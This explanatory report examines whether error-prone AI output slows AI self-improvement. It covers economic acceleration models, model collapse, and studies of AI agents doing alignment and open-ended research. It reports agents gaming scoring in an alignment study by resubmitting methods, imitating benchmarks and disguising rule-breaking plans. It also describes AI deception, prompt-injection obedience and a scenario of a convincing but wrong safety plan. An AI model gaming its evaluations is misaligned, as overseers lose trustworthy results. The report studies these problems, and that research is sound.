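Another remedy is to have AI review the code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai before they reached users. That would be a useful improvement for little human effort, but the estimate covers only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer finds bugs that go unnoticed.

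Even an experiment without bugs can mislead a laboratory. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a high score under those rules did not reliably predict what works on a larger scale.

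The laboratories' figures on code, agent use and automation don't count silent bugs. METR's assessment suggests that these bugs haven't cancelled the gains from AI at Anthropic, at least for abilities that benchmarks measure well. They could still have slowed the company's progress a great deal, because nobody knows how fast its models would have improved without them.

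## How errors affect the loop in which AI improves AI

METR judges that AI has probably made Anthropic's research faster, but that doesn't settle whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI for the next round of research. Low-quality output wastes part of the gain in every round. How much this weakens the loop depends mainly on whether the wasted share grows or shrinks as models improve.

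### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Algorithms here include everything about how a laboratory builds a model except the computing power it uses. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. A laboratory can use the computing power it saves to train a more capable model, which helps its researchers look for further methods.

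Many technologies contribute to their own improvement, as computers do when engineers use them to design new ones. The nine economists therefore ask a narrower question, which is whether AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

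Each of the three factors is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The first, the return to research, is how much efficiency eventually improves when a laboratory increases its research effort by 1%, and it is low if good ideas are getting hard to find. The second is how much additional research effort a more capable model is equivalent to. The third is how much more capable models become when algorithms get more efficient.

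Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They set the first factor, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third factor at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with computing power, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Nobody has measured the second factor, so they calculate that it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the three factors to multiply to 1 or more. One more ECI point, the difference between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

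One rough estimate is that productivity has actually risen by an average of 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no proven benefit for engineers. The estimate assumes that AI now quadruples what Anthropic's researchers produce, as they reported in March 2026.

A laboratory that makes its algorithms 10% more efficient gains about 0.6 ECI points. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, the laboratory's productivity rises by 5.5%, which eventually improves efficiency by another 5.5%. The next round adds only 3%, so the effect of the original improvement fades. If each point raised productivity by 15%, every round would add another 10%.

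AI can therefore greatly speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Progress can stay fast while laboratories keep adding staff and computing power. On these figures, the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, compared with five to ten times in Naam's earlier calculation.

### How uncertain both numbers are

The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates vary widely. The table shows the threshold for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

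| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Required rise in productivity per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a rise of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the economists assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

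The third factor is also uncertain. The economists assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power. But some algorithms bring large benefits only in very large training runs, so a laboratory that stopped adding computing power might gain less from them.

The 9% is even less certain than the threshold. It is based on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's help as much as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure is about 6%. The 9% also covers only people's work. Under Kwa's rule of thumb for limited computing power, a fourfold uplift would raise research productivity by only about 5% per point. The calculation also combines survey answers about Mythos Preview with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

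But an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. Suppose AI made researchers 1.25 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. Productivity would then have risen by about 3% per point in the first half and 16% in the second, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising. They conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

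Their calculation also leaves out revenue. Better models earn more of it, which pays for more computing power and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second loop to work more slowly, but it would make acceleration easier to sustain.

### Adding errors to the model

The economists' model has no separate term for low-quality output. The following extension adds one and doesn't appear in their paper. Suppose a laboratory loses a share t of its research productivity to checking, rework and the consequences of mistakes. Its useful productivity is then (1 − t) times what it would be without these losses. If a one-point rise in ECI increases productivity before losses by a share g, useful productivity grows by a factor of

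(1 + g) × (1 − t after the rise) / (1 − t before it).

If t stays the same, the last two terms cancel. A laboratory that always loses 60% of its productivity gets much less done than one that always loses 10%, but both improve by the same percentage when they get a better model. The table is based on 9% growth before losses.

| Share lost before | Share lost after one more ECI point | Growth in useful productivity |
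|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 60% | 60% | 9% |
| 30% | 26% | 15% |
| 30% | 32% | 6% |
| 30% | 36% | about 0% |

A small change in t can therefore matter more than a high level of t. If the share lost falls from 30% to 26% with a better model, useful productivity rises by the 15% that self-sustaining acceleration requires. If the share rises to 36% instead, the extra checking and repair use up almost all of the gain from the better model.

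But a laboratory can eliminate the losses only once. If it started out losing 30% of its productivity, the share lost, t, could fall fast enough to hold growth at 15% per point for between six and seven ECI points, or about five months at a pace of 15 points a year. A laboratory that started out losing half its productivity could sustain that growth for about ten months. Once t reached zero, growth would return to 9% per point. The laboratory would keep the higher productivity, but the acceleration would end unless something else had strengthened the loop in the meantime.

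A forecaster who sees productivity jump after a new release might wrongly expect every release to bring a similar jump. The 9% may include some of this effect, because the staff who said they produced four times as much were presumably counting their output after some of the checking. If their losses had been falling, growth before losses was below 9%.

Nobody has published a measurement of t for an AI laboratory, and it could plausibly rise or fall. In METR's review of AI-written pull requests, the more recent Anthropic models made fewer serious mistakes, which leaves less to repair. But AI also gives people more work to check, and checking is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. A laboratory could estimate t by having a random sample of researchers record how much time they spend checking and redoing AI work before and after a new model arrives. This estimate would still miss the harm from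 bugs that nobody notices.

### If AI also does the checking

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most detailed argument that the loop could sustain itself. It considers a future AI that can do every part of AI research without people. In a software intelligence explosion, such AI would improve faster and faster by finding better algorithms, even with a fixed amount of hardware.

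In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI's efficiency has doubled, so the same computers can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. The doublings keep getting shorter, and in theory progress becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take two, three and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

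Every paper in this example counts as real progress. If half of them were worthless, progress would still accelerate, but the first three doublings would take four, three and 2.25 months, and progress would become infinite after 16 months instead of eight. Progress would stop accelerating if the share of useful papers fell by a quarter with each doubling, from 100% to 75% to 56%, because every doubling would then take two months.

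Forethought expects errors to become less of a problem. With so many AI systems doing research, some could fix bugs and design flaws before an experiment runs, choose more informative experiments and stop them once the result was clear. This would lower t in the extension above. That is plausible for mistakes that AI can recognise, but a thousand copies of a model may all miss the same one. The argument also assumes that AI already does all the research, so it doesn't cover the present, when people still do much of the checking.

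Forethought estimates the return to research from how much additional work each doubling of efficiency required in the past. In image recognition, each doubling of total research effort produced about 1.4 doublings of efficiency (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4). After allowing for fixed hardware, Forethought's best guess for AI in general is between 0.5 and 2, and progress accelerates if the figure is above 1. The past figures already include the effect of human researchers' ordinary mistakes, so AI errors would change the forecast only if they set research back more or less than those mistakes did.

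This return is roughly the same as the first factor in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which they set at 1. Using Forethought's range instead would put their threshold anywhere between 8% and 31% per ECI point. The uncertainty about how quickly good ideas run out is therefore wide enough to include both a loop that fizzles out and one that accelerates, even before accounting for errors.

### Measuring the gain after errors

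The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift in principle already includes the time engineers lose to bad output, so the group doesn't estimate errors separately. In the group's mid-2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo puts current uplift at AI companies at about 2. He expects the amount by which it exceeds 1 to double every five months, so uplift would be 3 after five months and 5 after ten. By this simple calculation, it would reach 20 in about 21 months. He takes an uplift of 20 to mean that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding.

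Kokotajlo's figures convert roughly into growth per ECI point. At 15 points a year, the five-month doubling time corresponds to 6.25 points. Coding uplift then grows by about 6% per point now and by about 11% once it reaches 20. Even the higher rate would be below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%, and coding is only part of research. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, growth would eventually exceed the threshold.

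Kokotajlo acknowledges that staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but he argues that this barely affects the trend unless they exaggerate more than they used to. Similarly, a constant t leaves growth per point unchanged.

His colleague Brendan Halstead suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could hold AI coding back, which would include AI misjudging its own work or not doing what people intended. The measured uplift already includes any harm from these problems so far. But if technical skill improves faster than reliability, and programmers need both, unreliable AI could waste a growing share of the gain. Extrapolating from the years when skill was the main limit would then overestimate future uplift.

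A reader of the update objected that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. An engineer may produce 20 times as much with AI and still be needed to notice when it has misunderstood the task. Without that engineer, the 95% of the output that AI added could become unreliable. Uplift measures how well people and AI work together, so forecasters also need evidence of how AI performs without supervision.

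### If losses grow with scale

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to build better AI. But he thinks a self-sustaining loop would have to run without losing efficiency, and he expects "more loss and repetition" as laboratories add agents and computing power. Progress would then look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

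Agents based on the same model tend to think of the same solutions. Ten agents may try ten approaches, but a thousand will often repeat one another's work. People also have to give the agents useful tasks. Lambert thinks a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but that few people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that can be only partly divided. Suppose people have to do 10% of a project one step at a time, and agents can share the rest. Each added agent then speeds up the project, but by less than the one before. Ten agents make it about 5.3 times as fast, which is about half of the ideal tenfold speed-up, and 100 agents make it about 9.2 times as fast, which is about 9% of the ideal hundredfold speed-up.

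Another of Lambert's reasons is that agents work best when they can improve a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text. Building a leading model requires improving many abilities at once, and a change that raises one score may harm other abilities. An agent can therefore make a change that really does improve the result on its own test but that the laboratory can't use. People would also still compete over which projects get expensive computing power, although Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

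His argument works only if losses rise as he expects, since a constant loss would slow the loop without making progress linear. His evidence comes mainly from his own experience of training models and from earlier attempts to automate the design of AI, which didn't change his job. It helps explain how research works today, but it can't show how quickly new models will learn to coordinate agents or choose experiments.

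Lambert could still be right even though METR found a faster rise in the ECI scores of Anthropic's models, because a line can become steeper once and then stay straight. Whether progress looks like a straight line also depends on the scale. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of ECI points, so a steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined.

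### Losing part of each improvement

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds losses directly into the condition for acceleration, which is

χ × a / σ > 1.

Here a is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, and χ is the share of the potential gain that remains after all the steps to the next model. χ falls when AI's work fails evaluation, when nobody can run it safely, or when human review can't keep up. It can still be high with people involved if they check and use AI's work efficiently.

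Even a constant loss can prevent acceleration in Burtsev's model, while a constant t doesn't matter in the other model, because the two measure losses differently. Suppose better AI raises potential productivity from 4 to 16 times its original level. If half of all output is wasted at both stages, useful productivity rises from 2 to 8 times, which is the same fourfold growth. In Burtsev's model, setting χ at one half halves the growth rate, so useful productivity rises only from 2 to 4 times and the share of potential output lost rises from 50% to 75%. A constant χ below 1 therefore corresponds to a rising t, and the two models agree once losses are measured in the same way.

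Burtsev assumes that χ is currently one half and will rise towards 1 as AI gets better. In one of his scenarios, the left side of the condition starts at 0.75 and briefly rises to just over 1. If χ stayed at one half, the left side would never exceed 0.75, so the acceleration in that scenario depends entirely on the losses shrinking. Burtsev has no measurements of χ, a or σ and presents his scenarios as illustrations. They show that removing losses could make the loop accelerate, but they are not evidence that it will.

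Feedback below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop can still speed up progress substantially. In Burtsev's weakest scenario, which stays below that threshold, AI reaches his higher capability level after 74 years instead of 96. Acceleration can also end without any increase in errors, because research gets harder as AI approaches the limits of current methods.

The model also separates wasted work from delay. If a team spends six months testing a new model but makes good use of everything it learns, χ can be close to 1. The delay doesn't change whether improvements build on one another, but it limits how fast they can do so. When research is otherwise very fast, doubling the time between an improvement and its use in further research halves the rate at which gains build up. Careful checking could therefore slow an acceleration considerably even if it wasted no work.

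### Training on AI-generated data

Errors can also reach the next model through its training data. A reader of Lambert's essay compared models trained on AI slop to animals with mad cow disease. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this worry widely known. It found that when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one, rare features of the original data disappear and the models' output becomes narrower, which researchers call model collapse.

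Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, and each sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about a rare disease. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on. The text may contain no false statements, so checking every sentence for errors wouldn't prevent the loss.

This danger depends on AI text replacing human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that laboratories can keep their old data and add AI text to it. In its experiments, models trained on the growing mixture didn't collapse. Real laboratories are closer to this case because they have no reason to delete the human writing they already have. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains another remedy, which is to add new human data in every round.

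Other researchers doubt that mixing is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical work in which collapse persists despite mixing, and suggests that models may need fresh human data in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-generated data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* looks at whether a model's errors grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts it as collapse when a model does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. Suppose a model's error rate would be 10% with human data but levels off at 14% with a mixture of human and AI-generated data. This model hasn't collapsed by the first definition, but it may have by the second. Collapse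 in the first sense would mean that progress in the loop breaks down, whereas collapse in the second sense can mean only that progress is slower than it could have been.

### What kind of AI text helps

The comparison with the same amount of natural data can also be misleading, because a laboratory may have run out of good human text and have to choose between adding AI text and adding nothing. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models to test different mixtures of AI text and ordinary web text. The AI text was either web pages that a model had rewritten more clearly or new textbooks that it had written.

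With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text learned to predict text as accurately as models trained on web text alone, but five to ten times faster. Training on rewritten pages alone brought no such benefit. Models trained on textbooks alone, or on a mixture with two thirds textbooks, did clearly worse than those trained on web text, but a mixture with one third textbooks eventually led to better results than web text.

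These results suggest that AI text helps most when it stays close to human writing and makes up only part of the data. They also show that the same amount of AI text can help or harm depending on how a laboratory produces it. Part of the benefit may come from cleaning up poor web pages, since Kang and colleagues used unfiltered ones. A laboratory that already filters its data carefully might gain less.

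The study covers only one round, in which a new model learns from an older one's text, so it can't show what happens after ten rounds. Its largest models had three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading models have. Kang and colleagues also found signs that larger models tolerate less AI text. Their results don't contradict the proof about 0.1% of the data, because a mixture can speed up learning at first and still limit how good a model eventually gets.

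Later work mostly supports mixing real and AI-generated data, but not as a complete solution. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models trained only on AI-generated data inevitably collapse, and that models need a high enough share of real data to stay stable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a continued supply of human data the standard remedy. It also warns that relying on a few AI sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many. That could be a problem for a laboratory that generates most of its training data with its own best model.

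Model collapse has therefore become a reason to choose data carefully. It shows little sign of holding back the leading laboratories, whose models kept improving through 2026, but it could still slow them down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks data shortages will delay automated coding a little, especially where AI-generated data is unreliable.

Laboratories can also filter AI-generated data before training on it, an approach that *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies. Filtering still depends on reliable checking, and a model that can't recognise its own mistakes may select them as training examples for its successor. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes models' unreliable judgement of their own work as the main limit on self-improvement, and model collapse as a separate limit.

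Even if a filter removes every mistake from AI-generated training data, the data can still lack examples of some skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examines models that learn to follow instructions from examples they generate themselves. Over repeated rounds, such models can lose rare skills because their examples seldom cover them. The average score on a benchmark of mostly common tasks can rise while this happens, so a laboratory has to test the rare skills separately to notice the loss.

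## Work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check

Bad AI output does little harm where a quick, reliable test can reject it. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 new versions of a slow program, and only five of them run faster and still give the right answers. If a computer takes a minute to test each version, it can test them all in under 17 hours, and a person only has to read the fastest one that passes. If a person had to judge every version, at 15 minutes each, the search would take 250 hours and probably wouldn't be worth doing.

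A test needs to be accurate as well as easy to run, since some tests pass code that a maintainer would reject. When nearly all attempts are bad, even a test that wrongly passes only a small share of them can pass more bad versions than good ones.

It is hard to check whether a research direction is a good one. An agent can propose 1,000 directions in an afternoon, but a team may need several months to find out whether one of them produces useful results. Even then, an experiment may fail because the team carried it out badly, not because the direction was poor. Someone has to use judgement to pick a few proposals to test, and the rest mostly add to what that person has to read.

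*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Proving a theorem is crisp, while working out what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily. For example, they can recognise a picture of a bus even though they may not be able to define what makes it one. Bad output is most dangerous on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is unreliable.

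### Ten safety problems with a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave the same model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, very different kinds of research to do. The first, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had the model do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen and colleagues chose ten common failures, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, deceiving people under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

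For each failure, five agents looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it misbehaved less. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and kept going for up to two days.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on one benchmark. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

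The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked. Using several tests seems to have been essential, because when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

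Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers couldn't use scores to improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of making many attempts than of who has better ideas.

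The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the researchers relied on other AI systems to spot the cheating, and they note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

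In another experiment, a weaker model, Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests the approach can also work on leading models, at least for these ten failures.

### Two research questions without a score

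The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested agents running Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers by other researchers that had not yet been published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

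The agents reviewed earlier research, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People extended the deadline, asked for clearer writing and fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents solved the other technical problems themselves. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the researchers' survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The papers were still bad. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the one on personas got a 2 and the other a 1. Both agents started with ideas much like the original authors' ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work.

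Over about 15 rounds of revision, the AI reviewer that the agents used to check their drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed serious objections next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues think AI may be better at recognising good research than at producing it. If so, laboratories could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers. The study can't confirm that AI is better at recognising good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

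Two papers is also a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI could slow science, helped run the study. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions, so the result doesn't depend on a single company's model, though newer models may do better.

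The two studies also differ in how well the agents had to do. In the first, they only had to improve on an untrained model, while in the second they had to meet the standard of a leading conference. But a score might well have prevented some of the failures in the second study. An agent that drops a good idea too early can see from a score that its next idea does worse. Without a score, it needs judgement to notice this, and these agents lacked that judgement.

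### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, how hard a result is to check depends on how its proof is written. An expert may need months to work through a long proof, but a computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in the programming language Lean.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro does in three hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If one expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take almost 14 years.

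Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error in one of them undermined the other two, which built on it. OpenAI revised 14 more.

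Checking the rest has been slow. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that still only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one was verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have published the verified results first, which would have spared experts some of the sorting.

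A machine-checked proof can make even a badly written manuscript useful, because a reader who knows that a computer has confirmed the result has a reason to keep reading. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

But Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean, which may not be what the paper says. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written one. Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem, but mathematicians who study the paper are trying to understand an argument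 that Lean hasn't checked.

Lean also cannot show that a result is new or worth having. In August, OpenAI presented ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

The release also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

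### When AI improves only half of the process

Building a better AI model involves some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple example to show what could happen if AI speeds up only the first kind. Training a model requires two algorithms, and AI can improve only the second. The efficiency of each, A₁ and A₂, is one divided by the computing power it uses. Because the two costs add up, the overall efficiency A follows from

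1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Say each algorithm needs 100 hours of computing at first. The table shows what happens if AI keeps doubling the efficiency of the second.

| Efficiency of the second algorithm | Hours for the first | Hours for the second | Total hours | Overall gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 200 | – |
| 2 times | 100 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 4 times | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% |
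| 8 times | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 11% |
| 16 times | 100 | 6.3 | 106.3 | 6% |

Even if the second algorithm needed no computing at all, the first would still take 100 hours, so overall efficiency can't more than double. Amdahl's law sets the same kind of limit on the speedup from dividing work among agents. At first, better AI might speed up research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. The feedback then weakens, and progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the first algorithm too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

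A spurt can still be large. If the second algorithm accounted for 180 of the 200 hours, overall efficiency could rise almost tenfold before progress stalled.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run on less computing power. They expect it to help less with a model's architecture, its basic design, because a new one is much harder to check. They call for data on which algorithms AI improves most. Some of the easily checked work may run out soon, because software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

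The stall isn't inevitable, because the example assumes that nobody improves the first algorithm. Human researchers would probably work on whatever was holding them back. It is also possible that most of what makes AI better at AI research is easy to test. Progress could then keep accelerating in algorithms, coding and parts of mathematics while AI improved much less at work that is hard to check.

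### Would slop do more damage to safety research?

Bad output could become dangerous if AI improved faster at building AI than at judging whether AI is safe. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth considers this a more likely route to catastrophe than an AI that deliberately deceives its makers. In his scenario, a laboratory uses an early, useful AI to work out how to make a far more capable one safe. The AI produces a plan that looks right but isn't. The laboratory can't safely test the plan, so it builds the more capable AI and discovers the mistake too late.

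Some people who share this worry conclude that safety researchers should help make AI less prone to slop. They want AI that recognizes the limits of its knowledge, applies that knowledge wherever it is relevant, and corrects its mistakes instead of defending them. They base part of their case on experience with models such as OpenAI's o1, whose proofs could look convincing while assuming what they were meant to prove. The proof checker Lean can now catch that mistake in mathematics, but most arguments about AI safety can't be written in Lean, so the worry still applies to them.

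One objection is that an AI that produces slop is a weak AI. If its ideas for making AI safe sound good but fail, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail too, and no one would build a dangerous AI. Supporters reply that a laboratory can quickly test whether an idea improves a model now and discard it if it doesn't. An idea that seems to work but causes trouble later is much harder to catch. They therefore see the main divide as between short-term and long-term effects, rather than between capabilities and safety.

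Critics also warn that reducing slop would speed up the development of dangerous AI. An AI that understands complicated subjects, instead of just sounding as if it does, is more useful both for safety research and for building more powerful AI. Some critics think this understanding is the main thing current AI lacks, and that adding it would bring dangerous AI closer by as much time as it saves safety researchers.

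Supporters accept that work on both safety and dangerous AI would speed up, but they hope safety would gain more. For example, each improvement might bring the knowledge to make AI safe three days closer and dangerous AI one day closer. If dangerous AI were 900 days away and the safety knowledge 1,000 days away, fifty such improvements would bring both to 850 days. If each improvement sped up both equally, the safety knowledge would always arrive 100 days too late, and people would have less time to do anything else about the danger. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it probably varies from one improvement to the next.

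Supporters also argue that companies are racing ahead anyway, so it is better if the companies' AI makes fewer mistakes. Supporters would much rather an AI admit it can't solve the safety problem than offer a convincing wrong answer. Critics reply that people can talk themselves into believing they have solved it without help from AI. An honest answer helps only if the company listens, and at least one supporter agrees that sharing improvements that reduce AI's mistakes would be a bad idea if companies ignored their own AI's doubts.

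### Is capability research really easier to check?

The dispute rests on the assumption that research on making AI more capable is easier to check than research on making it safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute defend this assumption. To make a model more capable, researchers can train it, measure how well it does on a benchmark, and adjust the training. But they can't find out whether a model is dangerous by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

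Such evidence is also hard to combine. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three miss it in one case out of 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but in one case out of ten if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues think shared blind spots are more likely when AI does the research, because the agents have the same training. They also expect AI to make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which could reveal to the model that someone is testing it.

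However, the two studies don't fit a simple division between capabilities and safety. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked on safety problems but had quick, informative tests. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the question about unfamiliar data had less to do with safety than the one about personas, and the agent did even worse on it. Capability researchers also face choices that are hard to check, such as which of many ideas to try in an expensive training run. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on such open-ended work.

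The claim is more convincing for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test tasks won't reveal it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. If each task takes an agent days, they can't try hundreds of methods as they could with 30-minute training runs. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. They add that some failures have no benchmark because these failures are new or seemed too minor in weaker models.

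Mistakes in capability research are also easier to recover from. If a training method doesn't work, the laboratory wastes computing power and finds out when the new model performs poorly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most fields correct their errors this way, through later experiments and experience. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model, and by the time anyone notices the error, it may be too late to correct it.

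## The argument that better models will remove the problem

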